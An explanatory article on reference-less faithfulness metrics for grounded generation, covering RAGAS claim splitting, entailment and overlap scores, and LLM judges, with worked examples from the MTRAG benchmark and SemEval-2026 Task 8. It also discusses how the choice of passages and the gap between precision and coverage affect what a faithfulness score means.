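# Reference-less faithfulness metrics in grounded generation, and how they leak when computed on submitted outputs

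## Grounded generation and how it is scored

Grounded generation means producing text that should rest only on source passages supplied to the system. A typical example is a bank's chatbot that may answer only from the bank's help pages. A large language model (LLM) usually generates the text. In many systems, a search engine first finds the passages. This combination is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Grounding is meant to stop the model from filling gaps with material from its training that may be wrong or out of date.

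Developers can measure how well a system keeps to its passages in broadly two ways. They can compare its answer with one that a person wrote or corrected, or they can check its claims directly against the passages, without a human answer. The direct check costs less, and anyone who has the passages can run it, including a competitor who has not yet submitted an answer. Once competitors have used the check to pick their answers, a high score is harder to interpret. This problem arose in a 2026 contest built on the MTRAG benchmark.

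### An example

Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MTRAG*, give an example about Doctor Strange, the Marvel comics character. After two earlier exchanges, the user wants to know how many films he appears in. The system has three passages to work from, and two of them bear on the question:

- One passage lists the 2016 film *Doctor Strange*, *Thor: Ragnarok* and *Avengers: Infinity War*, an untitled *Avengers* sequel still to come, and a 2016 animated film, *Hulk: Where Monsters Dwell*.
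- Another passage adds a 1978 television film, *Dr. Strange*, and dates the coming *Avengers* film to 2019.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered with six titles, four of which are in the passages. The fifth, *Avengers: Endgame*, is the 2019 sequel, though no passage gives its name. The sixth, *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, is a real film with Doctor Strange in it, but the passages don't mention it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the passages support an answer's claims, whether or not those claims are true, so the sixth title is correct but unfaithful.

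### Scoring with a reference and without one

A reference answer is an answer written or corrected by a person that evaluators can compare outputs against. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) divides automatic metrics by whether they need one. A reference-based metric measures how closely the output matches the reference. A reference-less metric (many papers write "reference-free") uses only the output and the input. Here, the input is the question, the earlier turns and the passages.

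The two approaches treat the Doctor Strange answers differently. The reference answer names some of the films without giving an exact count. It omits the 1978 television film and includes *The Amazing Spider-Man*, apparently by mistake, since the third passage mentions that title while recounting the character's history in the comics. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did mention the 1978 film. A comparison with the reference gives it no credit for this, but a reference-less faithfulness check would count the claim as supported. Of GPT-4o's six titles, the same check would find four supported, one unsupported and one (*Endgame*) open to argument, for a score of 4/6 or 5/6. GPT-4o's omission of the 1978 film would not lower its score.

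References are expensive, and one is often too few because writers can express the same information in many ways. Ito and colleagues add that a reference-based metric performs badly when its references are scarce or poor. The Spider-Man slip suggests that even human-reviewed references can be poor. However, many reference-less metrics need human ratings as training data, and the evidence on which kind of metric is more accurate is mixed. Some studies found reference-less metrics less accurate, while Kasai and colleagues found in 2022 that they did better where references were few.

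Unlike a reference-based metric, a reference-less one works when no reference exists, so developers also use it to choose among a model's candidate outputs before a user sees any of them, and as a reward signal in training.

### LLM judges

Many recent metrics rely on an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The judge may rate a single answer (pointwise), pick the better of two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise). The prompt may or may not include a reference answer, so an LLM judge can be reference-based or reference-less.

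It is still unclear how far such judges can be trusted. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared current models' verdicts on long documents with those of human experts. The best configuration, Qwen3-Max given a reference, reached an accuracy of 0.67. The mean over 32 combinations of model and prompt was 0.56, while random guessing between two documents would give 0.50. References raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.59, with the largest gain (0.55 to 0.82) on a dataset where the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct.

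The order in which a judge sees two texts can also affect its verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the positions of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier verdict on 79% of pairs, against 11% for Kimi-K2.6. Judges probably fail in the same way on short grounded answers, but the rates may differ, because the documents in this study averaged over 9,000 tokens (word fragments), while responses in MTRAG average about 97 words.

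### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings. The three common correlation coefficients all range from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

- Pearson's coefficient measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter.
- Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, so only the order counts.
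- Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs that the two scorers order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties.

Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores the same answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, which swaps the middle two. Pearson's coefficient is 0.83, Spearman's is 0.80, and Kendall's is 0.67 because the metric and the people order five of the six pairs the same way. If the metric had given the last answer 0.41 instead of 0.9, Pearson's would drop to about 0.70 and the other two would not change. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients differ even for the same pair of rankings, so a value of 0.5 on one does not mean the same amount of agreement as 0.5 on the other.

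It also matters a great deal what is being correlated. Take m systems that each answer n questions. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out two calculations, where C is any of the coefficients above, X holds the human scores and Y the metric's:

- Instance-level (or sample-level) agreement is (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ). For each question i, it correlates the scores of the m answers, and then it averages over the questions.
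- System-level agreement is C(X̄, Ȳ). It averages each system's scores over all questions first, and then correlates the m averages.

Averaging removes much of the noise in single judgements, so metrics tend to agree with human judgements more at the system level. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of the field, traces this pattern back to work by Novikova and colleagues in 2017. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues had experts rank research reports from six systems and compared the rankings with an LLM judge's scores. Kendall's tau-b was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports, where they matched individual scores to individual human labels.

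Six systems make only fifteen pairs, so a single swap moves the system-level coefficient by about 0.13, and leaving out one system (Elicit) raised it to 0.70. The experts agreed with each other on only 55% of comparisons, which limits how well any metric could do on single reports. Still, the gap between the system-level and single-report results matters when someone uses a metric to choose among candidate answers, because a metric that ranks whole systems tolerably well may be a poor guide to which of two answers to the same question is better.

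### The MTRAG benchmark and its three scores

MTRAG consists of 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns, where a turn is a question and its response. They cover four domains: Wikipedia articles, financial advice from an online forum, US government web pages, and a cloud provider's technical documentation. The benchmark has 842 evaluation tasks, each made up of one user question and everything said before it. For some tasks, the documents don't contain an answer, and the correct response is to say so.

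To build the conversations, paid annotators chatted with a working RAG system. At each turn they adjusted the passages it had found and, for 92% of the replies, corrected the text. The corrected versions became the reference answers. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark, has 666 tasks in six domains. It keeps the same three scores but replaces GPT-4o-mini with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge.

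All three scores run from 0 to 1:

- RB_alg is reference-based and uses no LLM judge. It combines a measure of overlap in meaning with the reference (Bert-Recall), a measure of shared phrasing with the reference (Rouge-L) and a comparison of the answer with the passages (Bert-K-Precision).
- RB_llm is also reference-based. Four LLM judges in the original benchmark rate the answer's faithfulness, appropriateness and completeness with the reference and passages in view, and the median rating counts.
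- RL_F is reference-less. It is the faithfulness score from the RAGAS toolkit, in which an LLM judge checks the answer's claims against the passages.

All three metrics are adjusted using a separate LLM judge, which first detects whether the response amounts to "I don't know". Such a response scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if the passages contain a full or partial answer. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question scores 0. Without this adjustment, the metrics score correct admissions of ignorance too low, because these contain little that a passage could support. On 55 unanswerable questions, the reference answers had an RL_F of 0.18 before the adjustment and 0.87 after it.

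The contest ranked systems by the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which stays close to the lowest score. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.2488 for RB_alg, 0.2703 for RL_F and 0.6508 for RB_llm. The ordinary average of these is 0.39, but the harmonic mean is 0.32 because the high RB_llm score does little to offset the two low ones.

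GPT-4o's baseline scores give a rough idea of how much a higher faithfulness score raises the total. For answers written from the reference passages, it scored 0.69 on RL_F, 0.73 on RB_llm and 0.46 on RB_alg, which combine to 0.60. Raising RL_F alone by 0.15 would bring the total to 0.63, while the same rise in RB_alg alone would bring it to 0.67. Even the smaller gain could change a ranking. In the baseline ranking on IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the reference answers came first with 0.89, followed by the two best models with 0.60 and three models tied for fourth place with 0.57.

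### Who holds what, and when

A shared task is a research competition in which organisers set a problem and every team runs its system on the same test data. SemEval, a long-running series of shared tasks on the meaning of language, included MTRAGEval as Task 8 in 2026. MTRAGEval had three parts: finding passages (Task A), answering from reference passages that the organisers supply (Task B), and finding passages and then answering from them (Task C). The dates below follow the tentative calendar in ACL's *Call for Participation*.

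| Period | What the teams hold | What the organisers keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | The whole MTRAG benchmark with its reference answers; the scoring scripts | The new test conversations |
| 10–20 January (Tasks A and C) | Test questions with their earlier turns; the document collections | Reference passages, reference answers, answerability labels |
| 21–31 January (Task B) | Test questions with their reference passages | Reference answers, answerability labels |
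| After the deadline | Official results; the full test conversations | |

In their *MTRAGEval* proposal, the organisers, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, promised test questions from new conversations, with at most one from each, because a later question would reveal the answer to an earlier one. Teams could resubmit until the deadline, but only the final submission counted. The results stayed hidden until the competition was over, so teams could not use their official scores to adjust their systems.

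Each team had about ten days per phase to work alone with the test questions. A window of that length is not unusual. The automated translation evaluation task at WMT (2026), the machine translation conference, released its test data on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August.

During the Task B phase, a team had the questions, the passages, its own draft answers and the public scoring scripts. It could not compute RB_llm or the two parts of RB_alg that compare an answer with the reference, but it could compute RL_F and the third part of RB_alg, Bert-K-Precision. The only RL_F input it lacked was the answerability label, so its RL_F score could differ from the official one wherever it misjudged whether a question had an answer.

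## What a faithfulness score measures

An answer is faithful if the passages support every claim in it. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the RL_F score, counts a claim as supported when a reader could infer it from the passages. Most answers are only partly supported, so most metrics report the share of claims that are supported. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that this share is a precision, so it is unaffected by what an answer leaves out.

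### What faithfulness is not

Four other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness:

- **Truth:** the claim holds in the world.
- **Correctness:** the answer gives the user the information they asked for, and gets it right. Evaluators usually judge this against a reference answer.
- **Relevance:** the answer addresses the question, rightly or wrongly.
- **Citation support:** the particular passage cited for a claim supports that claim.

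Suppose a user asks when a library closes on Fridays. Passage 1, from an old leaflet, gives 6 p.m. Passage 2 gives the year the library was founded, 1911. The library has since changed its hours and now closes at 5 p.m. Four possible answers, with their citations in brackets, separate every pair of properties:

| Answer | Faithful | True | Correct | Relevant | Citation supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
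| It closes at 6 p.m. (passage 1) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It closes at 5 p.m. (passage 1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It was founded in 1911 (passage 2) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It closes at 6 p.m. (passage 2) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Real answers often mix these properties. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 where the band One Direction is from. The model answered London, which matched the reference, and accurately added Mullingar, an Irish town that the passage doesn't mention. The answer is therefore correct but only partly faithful.

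The *GroUSE* benchmark (Muller, Loison et al., 2024) tests the opposite case. Some of its source passages contain absurd information, and an answer that repeats it should get full marks for faithfulness. These tests detect judges that rely on their own knowledge instead of the passage.

Researchers define faithfulness differently. Muller and colleagues use a yes-or-no faithfulness score that also requires correct citations, so the last answer in the table would fail. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) had people judge faithfulness in question answering by agreement with a ground-truth answer, which is closer to what most others call correctness. Scores from papers with different definitions aren't comparable.

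### How RAGAS computes the score

RAGAS faithfulness takes three steps:

1. An LLM receives the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. Call the set of statements S.
2. An LLM receives the passages and the statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the passages support it. Call the set of supported statements V.
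3. The score is F = |V| / |S|, the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

The original version used GPT-3.5 for both LLM steps. The toolkit also has a separate score for answer relevance. An LLM writes several questions that the answer could fit, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. Katsis and colleagues tried this score on MTRAG and found it unsuitable, because many questions in a conversation make no sense on their own.

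To see the faithfulness calculation at work, take a passage on dragonflies from the study by Adlakha and colleagues. It gives a maximum speed of 36–54 km/h and an average cruising speed of about 16 km/h. It adds that dragonflies can travel 100 body-lengths per second forwards and three backwards. Suppose a system answers:

> Dragonflies have a maximum speed of 36–54 km/h and cruise at about 16 km/h. They can travel 100 body-lengths per second forwards and three backwards, and no other insect is faster.

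An LLM might split this into five claims:

1. Dragonflies have a maximum speed of 36–54 km/h. (supported)
2. Dragonflies cruise at about 16 km/h. (supported)
3. Dragonflies can travel 100 body-lengths per second forwards. (supported)
4. Dragonflies can travel three body-lengths per second backwards. (supported)
5. No other insect is faster than a dragonfly. (not supported)

The score is 4/5, or 0.80. But nothing in the method fixes the number of claims at five, and other ways of splitting the same answer give other scores:

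| How the answer is split | Supported | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three claims: the two speeds in km/h, the two in body-lengths, the comparison with other insects | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| The five claims above | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| The same five, plus "dragonflies can fly forwards" and "dragonflies can fly backwards" | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |

If u of an answer's n claims are unsupported, the score is 1 − u/n. Splitting supported material into smaller claims raises n without changing u, so the score goes up. Splitting an unsupported claim into several unsupported ones lowers the score. Only an answer that is wholly supported or wholly unsupported should get the same score however an LLM splits it.

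Some evaluators don't use a fraction. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing rule, so the dragonfly answer would score 0.

### How much the splitting matters in practice

Sentences in real text often contain several claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used an LLM to split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets into claims, and got an average of 4.7 claims per sentence in one dataset and 5.0 in the other. If one detail in such a sentence is unsupported, a metric that scores sentences counts the whole sentence as unsupported, while one that scores claims counts only about a fifth of it.

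*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tested several splitting methods with FActScore, a 2023 metric that also divides supported claims by all claims, and found that the score depended on the method. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the method split the text better. With one method, the text being split supported only 86% of the resulting claims, so the other 14% were errors by the splitter, not the system under test.

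Newer splitters can be much more accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 responses. All but one were true to the response, 397 made sense on their own, and the LLM missed only three claims. The sample is small, and the check didn't cover how finely the LLM should have split the text, so two accurate splitters could still produce different scores.

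Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose an answer says that a company's sales fell because it raised prices, but the passages report both events without linking them. If an LLM splits the sentence into "sales fell" and "the company raised prices", both claims pass and the unsupported causal link is never checked. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore require claims to preserve any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relation in the original sentence.

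There may be no single best claim size. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), Lu and colleagues found in 2025 that the best size depends on the model that checks the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones helps when each smaller claim has its own matching evidence and reliable verdicts. With coarser evidence and noisy verdicts, splitting can make no difference or do harm.

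The checking step also adds variation. Muller and colleagues ran RAGAS and DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, on their tests with GPT-4 as the judge. The toolkits define faithfulness similarly, but their results differed significantly, which Muller and colleagues attributed to the prompts. In one test, an answer about Pluto and Neptune included some irrelevant but well-supported history. Human annotators gave it a faithfulness score of 1, and RAGAS gave it 0.75.

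A small change in the definition of support can matter even more. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval, which counted a claim as faithful unless it contradicted the passages. Answers that a model wrote without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict, while answers written with passages scored only 0.893 to 0.902. Under the RAGAS definition, the answers written without passages should score close to 0, since nothing about the question follows from an empty set of passages.

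### Other kinds of metric

Several older methods measure faithfulness without asking an LLM to split the answer, and some of them survive inside current systems.

**Entailment models.** An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To score an answer, a typical metric compares each of its n sentences sⱼ with every passage sentence pᵢ, keeps the best match, and averages:

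score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(pᵢ implies sⱼ)

One version of SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022 for checking summaries, works this way. The formula keeps only the best single match, so a fully supported sentence may get a low score if it combines facts from two places in the passages. Ito and colleagues add that models trained on general entailment data transfer poorly to generated text.

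Small trained classifiers are still useful where speed matters. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a checker built into a working RAG system in *Fast and Faithful*. They found LLMs too slow and costly for interactive services, while small classifiers often missed evidence because they could only read part of a long document. Their checker reads the whole document and is fast enough for live use.

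**Question-answering metrics.** These metrics generate questions from the output, answer each one twice (once from the output and once from the passages) and compare the two answers. For a set of questions Q:

precision = (1/|Q|) Σ match(answer from the passages, answer from the output)

QuestEval (Scialom et al., 2021) generates questions from both the output and the source text, tries to answer each set using the other text, and compares the answers by word overlap. It combines the two results in a harmonic mean, so it rewards coverage as well as faithfulness. QAFactEval (Fabbri et al., 2022) generates questions only from the output and compares the answers with a trained model.

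The comparison method matters because word overlap can be misleading. If the answer from the passages is "9.9 mph" and the answer from the output is "15 mph", half the words match, so the wrong number gets half credit. Bad questions and weak question-answering models also cause errors.

These metrics are mostly no longer used for RAG answers, but the idea is still applied elsewhere. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses generated questions to test the explanations models give for their own predictions.

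**Overlap with the passages.** K-Precision, which Adlakha and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the passages. BERT-K-Precision, which is part of MTRAG's RB_alg score, replaces exact matches with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each token's meaning in its context. For each token x of the answer a, it finds the most similar token y in the passages:

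BERT-K-Precision = (1/|a|) Σₓ maxᵧ cos(x, y)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The calculation takes little compute and needs no judge, but it measures how similar the answer is to the passage, not whether the passage supports it. Suppose a passage reads "The toolchain is available in São Paulo" and the answer is "The toolchain is not available in São Paulo". Seven of the answer's eight words are in the passage, so K-Precision is 0.875 even though the answer contradicts the passage. Contextual embeddings may lower the score somewhat, but they don't test whether the answer follows from the passage.

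The two metrics also differ in scale. When Katsis and colleagues scored the answers of five models with both, RL_F ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 and BERT-K-Precision from 0.27 to 0.33. A BERT-K-Precision of 0.33 does not mean that two thirds of the answer is made up.

An LLM can also read the question, the passages and the whole answer, and return a single faithfulness score. Es and colleagues used a 0-to-10 score as a baseline for RAGAS. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1.

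Another version asks a yes-or-no question and uses the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score:

score = P("yes" | passages, question, answer)

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) does this to produce a training signal. One of its questions is whether the context supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems right.

A single direct rating takes only one model call and doesn't depend on how the text is split into statements, but it is hard to say what it measures. A rating of 0.8 could mean one serious error, several small ones or a general lack of confidence, whereas a RAGAS score of 0.8 means that the judge accepted four fifths of the statements, and a developer can look up which ones failed.

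**Citation checks.** Some systems must cite passages as they write. In the notation of *VeriCite* (2025), an answer consists of statements s₁, s₂ and so on, and each statement sᵢ cites its own set of passages Cᵢ. A simple citation score is the share of statements that their own citations support:

score = (number of statements sᵢ that Cᵢ supports) / (number of statements)

Checking a statement against the passages it cites is stricter than RAGAS, which accepts support from any passage. Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark (2023) used an entailment model to check whether statements had adequate citations and whether the citations were needed. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) applies the idea to individual claims instead of sentences, and extends it to images, audio and video.

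In 2025 and 2026, the usual method is to split an answer into claims and have an LLM check them. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* calls this standard, and *ragR* (2026) brings the RAGAS metrics to R, a programming language for statistics. Developers often use single judge scores when they need to rate many answers cheaply.

### Hard cases

The definition does not settle whether several kinds of claim count as faithful. Bondarenko and colleagues complain that MTRAGEval gave systems and judges no shared rules on outside knowledge or on conflicts between the documents and real-world facts. Without such rules, the verdict on these claims depends on the judge model and its prompt.

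A true claim that is missing from the passages counts as unsupported under the definition, just as an invented one does. That is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, because users can't check such a claim against the bank's pages. But a developer can't tell from a low score whether the system is adding facts or making things up.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a geography benchmark, first checks whether each claim comes from the supplied text, and then whether the claim is correct. A correct claim from outside the text counts as recall, and an incorrect or unsupported one as hallucination. If the text conflicts with real-world facts, the benchmark scores the claim against the text. This gives more information than a RAGAS score, but someone has to check the outside claims against real-world facts, which reference-less metrics are meant to avoid.

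**Passages that contradict each other.** Suppose one passage has the library closing at 5 p.m. and another at 6 p.m. The RAGAS definition gives no rule for this. The result depends on how the checker handles the passages:

- If it checks them one at a time and accepts support from any of them, both closing times pass. An answer that gave both as fact would score 1 despite contradicting itself.
- If it reads all the passages together, the judge has to decide, and different judges may decide differently.
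- If it rejects any claim that some passage contradicts, both times fail.

The version of RAGAS in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* checks documents one by one because they don't all fit into the model's input, while the original prompt presents the context as a whole. When sources disagree about a library's closing time, the safest answer attributes each closing time to its source ("the leaflet gives 6 p.m., but the website gives 5 p.m."), since the passages support that answer under any sensible rule. But if the splitter drops the attribution and extracts "the library closes at 6 p.m." as a claim, the score again depends on how the metric handles conflicting passages.

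Bondarenko and colleagues describe a user who has heard that a software toolchain isn't available in South America. The passages state that it is available in São Paulo. The expected answer was that the user is mistaken, because São Paulo is in South America. Their system replied only that the toolchain is available in São Paulo, leaving the inference unstated.

A strict checker prefers the less helpful reply. The system's answer contains one claim, which comes straight from the passages, so it scores 1/1. The expected answer contains three:

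1. The toolchain is available in São Paulo.
2. São Paulo is in South America.
3. The user's information is wrong.

The passages state only the first of these three claims. The second is common knowledge, and the third follows from the other two. The better answer scores 1/3 if the judge accepts only what is in the passages, and 3/3 if it also allows basic geography.

Bondarenko and colleagues say the judge overestimated the answer because the judge made the link to South America itself. Strictly speaking, though, the system's reply was faithful. It didn't respond directly to the user, but a faithfulness score isn't designed to measure that.

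The RAGAS paper doesn't settle how much inference to allow. Its definition allows claims that can be inferred from the context, but the judge is prompted to check whether the information present in the context supports them, and could read that more narrowly. Almost any inference needs some background knowledge, so a workable rule would have to specify which kinds are acceptable.

An answer can rely on earlier dialogue. In the Doctor Strange conversation, an earlier reply said that he used to be a neurosurgeon, but the passages for the question about his films don't mention this. If the system had written "the former neurosurgeon appears in six films", a check against those passages alone would mark his old profession as unsupported, although the user had just read about it.

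The MTRAG guidelines allow a reference answer to be faithful to the passages or to earlier turns. The judges behind RB_llm also receive the previous conversation, with instructions to take it into account. But the published RAGAS method compares statements only with the context retrieved for the question.

This difference may be part of the reason why RL_F falls as conversations go on. With the reference passages supplied, Katsis and colleagues reported these averages for first and later turns:

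| Answers | RL_F, first turn | RL_F, later turns | RB_llm, first turn | RB_llm, later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The two models lose 0.12 and 0.24 on RL_F but only 0.02 and 0.04 on RB_llm. This could be because the models often repeat material from earlier turns. But faithfulness could also have really dropped, since RB_llm also rates completeness and appropriateness, which could hide the drop. The human answers could draw on earlier turns too, and they lost only 0.03. Rescoring the later turns with the conversation added to the passages would help settle the question.

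### Which passages the answer is checked against

An evaluator can check an answer against passages that the organisers supply or passages that the system retrieved. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) note in *Generate but Verify* that answers can be unfaithful because of errors in retrieval or in generation. Supplying the passages rules out retrieval errors, so the score reflects how well the model keeps to good evidence.

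Katsis and colleagues compared three settings on the same 426 tasks. Models received the reference passages, or the reference passages topped up to five with search results, or the top five search results alone. The models wrote new answers in each setting, while the human reference answers stayed the same. These are some of the RL_F scores:

| Answers | Reference passages | Reference passages plus search results | Search results only |
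|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The faithfulness score of the human answers fell by 0.19 when the search engine's results replaced the reference passages as evidence, although the answers had not changed. Annotators had written the answers from the reference passages, which the search engine often failed to find, so claims lost their support. Across the benchmark, the search engine's top five results contained on average about half of the relevant passages.

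The models' scores moved much less, because each model could adapt its answer to the passages it received. GPT-4o trailed the human answers by 0.17 with the reference passages and by only 0.02 with search results alone. The gap narrowed mostly because the human answers lost supporting evidence. GPT-4o's own score fell slightly, and Llama 3.1 8B scored a little higher with the worse passages.

A faithfulness score against retrieved passages measures whether the system stuck to what it found, not whether it found the right things. In one GroUSE test, an answer that accurately quotes completely off-topic passages should get the lowest mark for relevance and full marks for faithfulness. Similarly, in the biomedical study that used DeepEval, faithfulness scores were statistically indistinguishable across retrieval strategies, probably because the prompt told the model to use only the retrieved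 passages and to flag insufficient evidence.

Supplied passages may omit relevant evidence that the annotators didn't find. Bondarenko and colleagues raise this problem for broad questions, such as how to open a small business, where the evidence is scattered over many documents. If an evaluator checked a RAG system's answer against the supplied passages alone, a claim from another good document would count as unsupported.

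An RL_F of 0.7 in MTRAGEval's Task B, which uses supplied passages, is therefore not the same achievement as an RL_F of 0.7 in Task C, which uses retrieved ones.

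## What a high faithfulness score leaves out

An answer can score 1.0 on faithfulness and still be nearly useless. Omissions don't lower the score, so a single safe claim gets 1/1.

### Precision and coverage

Faithfulness is a precision. Its counterpart is recall, or coverage, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

- Precision: P = supported claims / all claims in the answer
- Coverage: R = relevant facts that the answer states / all relevant facts
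- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the user in the dragonfly example asked how fast dragonflies fly. The passage contains four relevant facts: the maximum speed, the cruising speed and the two speeds in body-lengths. The earlier answer stated all four and added an unsupported comparison with other insects. A terse answer might give only the cruising speed.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
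| Terse | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Full | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 |

The terse answer scores higher on faithfulness but much lower on F1. F1 gives precision and coverage equal weight, which won't suit every use. In medical advice, for example, one invented sentence may do more harm than three missing ones. Another option is to multiply the two scores. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compares research agents by faithfulness times recall, where recall is the share of the correct sources that the agent cited. Multiplying precision by coverage in the table would give 0.25 for the terse answer and 0.80 for the other.

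Coverage is harder to measure than precision because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) automates this step. Its method searches for documents on the question, uses an LLM to extract the facts, and uses an LLM judge to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. The ratings give each fact a weight, and weighted coverage is the total weight of the facts stated divided by that of all the facts. If the two speeds in km/h each had a weight of 1 and the two in body-lengths each had a weight of 0.5, the terse answer's coverage would rise from 1/4 to 1/3.

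Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of long-form questions. Every model had higher precision than coverage on two of the sets, but three of the six had higher coverage than precision on the third, LongFact. These figures depend on what the search found, since omitting a relevant fact that the search missed can't count against an answer.

### A test on Formula 1 data

Juan Santillana's *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (June 2026) avoids this problem by choosing a subject, Formula 1 racing, in which software can list the relevant facts. The software applies fixed rules to detailed public timing data to derive facts such as when a driver stopped to change tyres, which tyres the team fitted, and whether stopping before a rival gained a place.

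The benchmark has 7,253 instances from 157 races. In each one, a model receives the data and has to explain a decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. An LLM extracts the claims from the explanation, and software checks them against the data. Santillana compared six general-purpose models on a sample of 207 instances. These are the English and Portuguese results:

| Model | English: precision | Coverage | F1 | Portuguese: precision | Coverage | F1 |
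|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

In Portuguese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest precision but the highest F1 by a wide margin. It ranks the same way in Spanish, though there it leads on F1 by only 0.02. The headline result, that grok-4.3 has the highest precision in Portuguese and the lowest F1, is a weaker example because both margins are tiny (0.887 against GPT-5.5's 0.886 for precision, and 0.608 against Gemini's 0.617 for F1).

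The reordering varies by language. In English, grok-4.3 has the best F1 of the six models, although its English scores and DeepSeek's cover only about two thirds of the sample because a content filter blocked 71 inputs. The most precise model is therefore not always the least informative, but in all three languages it has a lower F1 than at least one other model.

Answer length does not fully explain low coverage. Santillana also trained several small models on explanations that software had written from the listed facts. In English, these models made about 5.6 claims per answer and covered 97% of the facts, while GPT-5.5 made 5.9 claims and covered 53%. Unlike the general-purpose models, the small models had learned which facts the benchmark counts. Some of the general-purpose models' low coverage may therefore reflect different criteria for which facts matter.

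To test this, Santillana prompted five of the models to include every fact the data supported, naming the types of fact. Mean coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, while precision held steady or rose. Most of the fall came from grok-4.3, whose coverage dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. The other four averaged about 0.55 before and 0.52 after, and two of them improved by about 0.1.

Coverage dropped surprisingly far for a prompt that asks for more facts, and a scoring fault could be the cause. Santillana mentions that failed calls to the claim extractor at one point counted as zero coverage, which reversed a ranking until a rescoring corrected it. The paper doesn't connect that fault to the new prompt, but the experiment is still only weak evidence that prompting can't raise coverage.

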